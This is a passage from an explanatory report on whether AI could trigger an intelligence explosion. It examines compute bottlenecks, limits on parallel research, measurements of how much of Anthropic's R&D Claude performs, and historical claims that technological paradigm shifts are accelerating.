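Forethought similarly argues that experiments, too, need less computation as algorithms improve, so they could keep getting faster even if a laboratory bought no more chips. Whether that would be enough depends on how far research labour can replace computing power. More labour might lead to better-designed experiments and pilot tests that use less computing power, or to a longer queue of ideas that all need testing on a large machine.

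Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute, using data on what the companies buy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and progress accelerates if the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the stock of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, a condition under which human researchers could have caused one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

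The table shows how much research effort rises if AI multiplies a laboratory's labour while its experimental compute stays fixed. The calculation gives labour and compute equal weight.

| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

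Research can speed up a great deal even if there is a ceiling on the speed-up. Tom Davidson sets out the compute objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a value equivalent to σ = 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that would still fit a decade of progress into four months. The table also shows why the question is hard to settle from experience. Doubling the labour gives almost the same result in every row, and the results diverge only when labour grows far beyond anything in the historical record.

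Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute. They then calculated how compute per researcher changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

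Their second calculation assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Each such experiment takes more compute as those models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the leading models come to need 100 times as much compute. A laboratory responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher. If σ is calculated from raw compute, a tenfold fall in price and a hundredfold rise in purchases per researcher imply a value of 2. But each large experiment now costs ten times as much, and the laboratory still buys the same number per researcher.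 It did not replace any of them with labour, which had become relatively cheaper, so σ calculated from experiments is 0.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. They have better data for the first version, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed its result. The first estimate is also less stable. It fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently, while the second stayed near zero.

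The second estimate also has a weakness, because it relies on a single news report, the only source available, for how companies divide their compute. The report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

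Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated from guesses and some poll answers that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. If σ is 1, as he assumed, this estimate gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. Fixed compute would then weaken the loop without capping it, and *r* would have to exceed about 1.7 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate.

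Greenblatt thought it about as likely as not that software alone could sustain a large acceleration. A reader corrected an error in his first calculation, and he accepted the correction, which put the strength of the loop at 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. But he also came to think that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the supply of AI labour more than proportionally, because better algorithms make each AI researcher more capable as well as reducing the computing power it needs. If the supply rises with the square of efficiency, the strength doubles to 1.8.

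However, his guess about a tenth of the compute doesn't support the assumption that σ is 1, because it fits a σ of 0.5 equally well if compute has a weight of one-sixth. In that case, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort at most sixfold. To tell the two values of σ apart, we would need to know how research effort changes when labour grows and compute doesn't.

### Discoveries that small experiments miss

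Laboratories rely on small experiments to save compute, and an AI with good judgement could presumably rely on them even more. This works only if the small experiments identify the right ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important ideas of the past decade would have looked much less impressive in a small test.

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, reversed known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold improvement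 over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total at small scale was less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains from each improvement grew with scale. Most did not, but the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs rose from about 8-fold at a low level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extended to the compute used in 2023, the trend gives an early form of the Transformer a 352-fold advantage over LSTMs. Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between larger models and more training data, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct.

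Limits on compute could therefore prevent researchers from making discoveries as well as from using them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. For example, a new method's efficiency relative to the old one might double with every hundredfold increase in compute. If it were 0.8 times as efficient in a small test, it would be 1.6 times as efficient at 100 times the scale and 3.2 times at 10,000 times the scale. An agent that runs five-minute experiments and keeps only what helps, as in Karpathy's AutoResearch, would discard the method, and running more such agents would not change that.

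The finding also complicates the estimates of *r*. The lowest rate of progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, 2.5-fold a year, is Gundlach's figure for the largest scale. At small scale the figure is 1.5-fold, which would lower *r* from 0.8 to about 0.4. Part of past progress came from moving to larger runs, as the training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not expect to repeat that part.

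The largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. The reconstructed total is 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The study covers neither reinforcement learning nor anything discovered after 2023. Only two changes, both already made, produce the dependence on scale. Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt that small experiments can replace large ones, but they cannot show what AI researchers would find if they deliberately searched for small-scale improvements.

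### How many researchers can work at once

Even with unlimited chips, a million AI researchers would each need something different and useful to do. Trammell starts by contrasting research with ordinary production, where adding a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. A research team that repeats another team's work adds almost nothing, because two descriptions of a new algorithm are no more useful than one.

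Standard models allow for some waste of this kind. In Jones's equation with λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 63 times as fast. But in these models, adding researchers always speeds up progress further. Trammell considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process several times.

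He therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. If a laboratory can usefully employ ten times its present number of researchers, then with λ at 0.6 it can go four times as fast. Expanding its workforce further, from ten times to a thousand times its present size, adds nothing until the limit rises.

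What happens after full automation depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI research effort, it never gets in the way, and the standard models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than the technology that the research is improving, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but does not make it keep rising.

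As a result, a historical value of *r* above 1 no longer implies that progress on fixed inputs will explode, though a value below 1 still implies that it will not. This is because human research teams may never have grown fast enough to reach the limit. Trammell thinks they usually did not, and that a shortage of researchers was the tighter constraint. An automated laboratory could multiply its workforce far faster than any human institution has.

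AI teams have some advantages in coordination. New copies can start with the same knowledge and instructions as the old ones, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. They will presumably not leave to found competing companies, which removes another source of duplicated work. Trammell thinks that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. But a finite increase would only raise the limit, and a fast-growing population of researchers could reach it again.

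The same uniformity could also make AI teams duplicate more work. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases and ideas, and today they are much less diverse than a human team of equal size. The four agents in Athanor, for instance, all chose the same collection of training examples within an hour. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI researchers to differ from one another, perhaps more than people do.

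### Lambert's lossy loop

Lambert, who trains language models, thinks losses of this kind will keep the loop from taking off. In Interconnects he argues that the more compute and agents a laboratory applies to a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets. A researcher who moves from one coding agent to three or four gains a lot, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty.

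Lambert sees another loss in that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He recalls similar enthusiasm during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, for software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

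The last loss Lambert describes is political. Early gains from AI research have come from local optimisations that cost less than a million dollars a day, but experiments on the largest models take billions of dollars' worth of compute. Lambert does not believe that company leaders will let AI systems use that much on their own. He thinks this friction is small but permanent.

Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, but losses alone do not prevent acceleration. Suppose that without them each improvement would lead to another 1.5 times as large. If losses remove 20 per cent of the gain in every round, each improvement is still 1.2 times as large as the last, and the loop amplifies. At 40 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the loop fades. Lambert offers no measurement to show which case is closer to the truth. Part of his argument also depends on people having to supervise the agents,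 and that part would weaken if AI took over the supervision, though the limits on similar agents and on time for experiments would remain.

### Experiments that would help

Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. Several such experiments have been proposed, and some would be cheap.

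Trammell proposes finding the limit on parallel work by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and the same fixed period to work on it. When METR instead let agents work on NanoGPT until they stalled, the result could not show whether they were duplicating one another's work or had used up the easy ideas. If teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all start from the same program and stop after one day, they face the same supply of ideas, so differences in their progress reflect how well the work divides.

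Suppose that 10 agents achieve twice as much as one, but 100 achieve no more than 10 do. The researchers could then improve the agents' tools for sharing results and run the test again. If a small investment raises the number of agents that can usefully work in parallel from 10 to 100, the limit is unlikely to hold back an automated laboratory for long. If the number rises only to 12, the limit is a serious constraint. A series of such tests would show how fast the limit rises, and that rate determines which of Trammell's three outcomes occurs.

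To address the dispute about chips, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare what they produce. This would be much cheaper with AI agents instead of people. It would cost even less to ask the laboratory's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. But the table for σ shows that doubling labour would hardly distinguish a loop with a low ceiling from one with no ceiling, even if the managers answered accurately. A trial with agents could multiply labour by a hundred or a thousand, and the predictions differ widely at that scale.

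NanoGPT is too small to settle the question Gundlach and colleagues raise, which is whether small experiments can predict what works at larger scale. To find out, a laboratory would have to test the improvements its agents find in small experiments, along with a random sample of the ideas they reject, in much larger training runs. If the rejected ideas did badly at every size, small experiments would be a reliable guide and a shortage of chips would matter less. If a few of the rejected ideas performed best in the large runs, the agents would need more of those runs, and faster thinking would not shorten the wait for them.

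## How much of AI research AI now does

An intelligence explosion has to start with AI systems that do AI research better than people do. For decades nobody could check how close AI was to that point, but laboratories now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In November 2026, METR also reported on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic.

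### Claude's share of the work

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Company leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure is probably slightly low, because the software that credits lines to Claude misses some, and other programs, not people, generated part of the rest.

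Output per engineer is more informative than the share of code Claude writes, because a researcher could let Claude write every line and still work no faster if writing code was never what took the time. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it is based on the number of lines of code, regardless of quality.

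Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes but did not save four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to the job. People also cannot review new code as fast as it is now written, so Claude reviews proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its public website.

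In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

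By August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In roughly another two-thirds, Claude did large parts of the work while someone directed it closely, which brought the share at AL3 or above to more than 90 per cent. None of the work was at AL5. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

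Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records. The company acknowledged that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, since supervising it takes time.

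### Set tasks and open questions

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

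A real training run would not become 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. METR's agents soon stalled on NanoGPT, where human contributors had already found many of the improvements. The two results are compatible, because the speedup shows that Claude can remove known kinds of inefficiency much faster than a person can, but not that it will keep finding improvements once the familiar ones run out.

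In another experiment, Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

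Choosing the next step in research is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to be better 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 64 per cent.

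At these moments, the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. With success rates of 64 and 20 per cent, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in over two-thirds of all decisions. The test shows clear improvement between models, but falls well short of showing that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

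### Why estimates of productivity disagree

The most rigorous measurement, METR's randomised trial of early 2025, found that AI slowed programmers down. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

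In METR's study, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmer believed it had taken 80. METR warned against generalising from the slowdown. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) quotes METR's view that AI probably helps more on smaller projects or with less experienced programmers, and that the figure could change quickly. The models tested are also now far out of date. The evidence that people judge their own speed badly has lasted better.

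The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported relies on that kind of judgement. It was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams. The question was only about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra jobs. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. If its staff misjudged their speed by the same proportion as the programmers in METR's trial, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold, though the error may differ for other people using much better tools.

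METR (2026) criticized the sample size of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the coarseness of its questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It considered the results little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

Repeating the trial with newer models would be the obvious remedy, but Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, writes that METR could not run another randomised trial because programmers now like using AI so much. In a METR survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, respondents reported a gain of about twofold.

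Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by working from the eightfold rise in code. His simplest model assumes that researchers spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The estimated productivity gain barely depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers who code faster shift time to other tasks. To write eight times as much code in the time left for coding, they would have to code about 23 times as fast, and the extra time for other work would make them 2.75 times as productive. If code substitutes very well, they spend 95 per cent of their time on it, need to code only about 4 times as fast, and become 3.1 times as productive.

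The figure of eight is the weaker part of the calculation. AI may write more lines of code for the same job, as programmers in METR's trial did when they could use it. Correcting for that with the trial's rough central estimate reduces the gain to about 2. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend too long on coding because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did.

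In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It noted that people had put little effort into their answers and that one person's gain is not the same as the whole company speeding up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

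The figures seem to conflict largely because some measure a person's output and others a company's progress. In April 2026, Anthropic put AI's effect on its overall progress "well short of" a sustained doubling, though its staff had reported a fourfold gain in their own output a month earlier. Research also needs compute, so it speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires making them about 3.5 times as productive.

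### Are the models improving faster?

Measuring how fast the models improve avoids some of these problems, because that rate reflects everything that slows a laboratory down. METR worked at Anthropic from August to the end of October 2026, with access to internal test results, training data and about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

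The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines hundreds of mostly internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as notes by hugobowne point out. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's range is wider, which makes sense because the confidence interval cannot cover doubts about the index itself. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is.

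METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. That would leave algorithmic efficiency to account for it, and the increase needed is larger than a doubling suggests. If each extra point on Anthropic's index takes the same percentage increase in training compute, as on Epoch AI's, gaining twice as many points a year requires squaring the factor by which training compute and algorithmic efficiency together grow each year.

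Suppose that compute and better methods each used to contribute threefold growth a year, or ninefold together. If the combined pace doubled, growth would be 81-fold a year. Compute would still contribute a factor of 3, so better methods would have to contribute a factor of 27. That is three triplings a year instead of one, so methods would be improving three times as fast as before.

The table uses these assumptions to compare the productivity figures with METR's result. Greenblatt's formula converts each productivity gain into a research speed, which affects only the half of progress that comes from better methods.

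| Estimate | Researcher productivity | Speed of research | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. For that, AI would have to make researchers nearly six times as productive. This is well above Kwa's estimate, though his covers the spring, when the models were weaker. Either AI now helps much more than it did then, or the index overstates progress, or the conversion from pace to productivity is too crude. METR's range is wide enough to fit all three explanations.

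The 80 per cent is the hardest figure to check. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's account in June had not separated the effect of AI research from those of compute, data and human researchers, which METR did try to do. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the figure from the public version, and most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

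Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details would help other companies go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promises an analysis by Anthropic itself.

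Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they have. On METR's central figures, AI's own contribution is enough to fit about 1.8 years of progress into one, just below the threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

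The finding, however, weakens an earlier reason for doubt. After the release of Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress had accelerated, because a single strong model might be the product of an unusually large increase in training compute. METR had scores and compute figures for several later models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic had not yet released. With public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate has not changed.

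The scores fit a single doubling of pace around October 2025, which could be a one-time speed-up that needs no further feedback. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would rise again as newer models took over more of the work, but a year of scores is too short to show this. METR saw no limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, and thought there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

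### Release dates and generation times

If research cycles are getting shorter, the gaps between new models might shrink too. Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview by April 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company then completed training runs for three more models in July, August to September, and September to October. The gaps between its best models therefore seem to have shrunk from about five months to between one and two.

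This comparison mixes release dates with the dates when training finished, and a model can start doing research long before it is released. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release, and none of the three later models was public when METR reported. A company may delay a release to test a model, or because it lacks the chips to serve customers, without delaying its research. It may also release several versions of one underlying model within a few months. Release dates can therefore make a research cycle look longer or shorter than it is.

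Completion dates are closer to what matters, but they can mislead too, because training runs overlap. Suppose a laboratory starts a three-month training run on the first day of every month, and finishes its first model at the end of March. It then finishes another model every month. The earliest run that the March model can help prepare starts in April and ends in June, so the generation time is three months even though new models are finished one month apart.

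If a laboratory with a generation time of three months started two runs a month, the gap between runs would fall to two weeks but the generation time would not change. Outsiders could work out Anthropic's generation time only if the company published when each run began and which model helped prepare it. Ord's proposal that laboratories report their generation times would provide this information, which cannot be derived from published figures on Claude's share of the work.

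### From a quarter of the work to all of it

Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automation that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share of work that Claude leads rose from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August and kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 90 per cent around the end of 2027. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two figures would reach 90 per cent in early 2027.

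Even if AI led 100 per cent of tasks, a person would still supervise each one, because "leads" means AL4. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to hand over. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. McCandlish interprets the findings as showing that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. By that standard, the first step of the argument is well under way but incomplete. OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

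Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Unlike the index, this would separate important work from routine work. Suppose that 20 changes made a new model more efficient than the last, and Claude proposed and tested 15 of them without help. If those 15 account for 10 per cent of the gain, people are still responsible for most of the progress. If they account for 80 per cent, the laboratory depends mainly on AI for new ideas, even if its staff spend all day checking the results.

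A figure for the share of AI research done by AI would be easier to interpret alongside records of how researchers divide their time and how much a laboratory spends on running AI compared with salaries. If progress sped up after researchers moved from writing code to choosing experiments, they were probably spending the freed time well. A laboratory whose researchers moved to reviewing code, with no change in the pace of progress, would have automated a great deal of work without shortening its research cycle.

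## Whether paradigm shifts would come closer together

METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025, but this is progress within an established approach. Singularity writers often predict that paradigm shifts will also come closer together. In the philosophy of science, a paradigm shift occurs when a new basic framework replaces a field's old one, as when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. Singularity writers use the term for almost any major advance, and their main evidence that the gaps are shrinking is historical.

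### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution and technology both speed up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. A single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. Another technology then takes over, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift, and the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

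His main example is the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, which he plotted for 49 machines across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Five technologies in turn kept this growth going: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

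Kurzweil claims more broadly that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, so the time between them halves. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure follows if each whole decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the last as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is about 14,800 years.

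Even this law does not produce singular growth. The interval in Yudkowsky's four-year series halves with every step, whereas Kurzweil's halves every ten years. If shifts came five years apart in 2000, they would come less than two days apart in 2100, but only a finite number would have happened by then.

The history of computing supports the idea of successive S-curves better than the idea that paradigm shifts come closer together. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors succeeded one another within about two decades. The integrated circuit dates from about 1958, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to replace flat chips in the 2010s. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but computers still run on integrated circuits after 68 years. Performance kept doubling for most of that time without the kind of shift Kurzweil had in mind.

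Kurzweil also measures different things in different places. For the printing press, he counts the century or so that people took to adopt it, but his charts of history show the time between events. People can adopt each technology faster without inventing the next one any sooner.

### Lists of milestones

The best-known of those charts, in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer by how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples of time. The events lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

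Someone who remembers recent events better than older ones could produce such a line even if nothing had accelerated. Suppose one important event happens every year, and this person lists those of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years ago. The gaps between them are 9, 90, 900, 9,000 and 90,000 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on the chart. Someone who made a list the same way in the year 1000 would have found the same acceleration leading up to that year.

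Critics also objected that Kurzweil had chosen events to fit his theory. He replied with fifteen lists, nearly all by other people, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists show a similar pattern, which answers this objection well. But they don't solve the problem of memory, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date.

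The physicist Theodore Modis had already gathered many of these lists. He first used 20 milestones drawn up with colleagues, but critics told him that the choice could be biased. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) therefore combined thirteen lists, with 302 dates in total, into 28 milestones. Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to that time, so his complexity values contain no information beyond the dates.

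Modis fitted two curves to the result. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 47 per cent of the one before, and the next gaps after the mid-1990s would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. Infinitely many such gaps would add up to about 25 years, so this trend implies a singularity around 2020. On the logistic curve, which rises and then falls off, the gaps had reached their minimum around 1990 and would lengthen to 38, 45 and 69 years.

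Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fitted the data at a confidence level of 70 per cent, against 30 per cent for the exponential. These levels measure how well each curve fits, and 30 per cent is still acceptable. The choice also depends heavily on recent milestones, for which there is the least evidence. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format distorted the dates. Modis added a thirteenth list of his own to fill the gap.

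About twenty years later, Modis checked the forecasts. The exponential curve had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none, while the logistic curve implied one around 2033. The missing milestones count against the exponential curve only if he was right to leave out candidates such as the smartphone and deep learning. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) then dated an AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast.

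In that 2026 list, the last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest gap is the shortest, so the slowdown that Modis predicts does not yet appear in his data. He expects the next milestone around 2050, after another 27 years. Andrey Korotayev also interprets the supposed singularity as a turning point after which change slows. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same milestones could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

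### Population and output

Estimates of population and economic output avoid the problem of choosing milestones, but they have other problems. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used population estimates going back a million years. In his model, more people make more inventions, everyone can use each invention, and better technology feeds more people. The model predicts that the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population.

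| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
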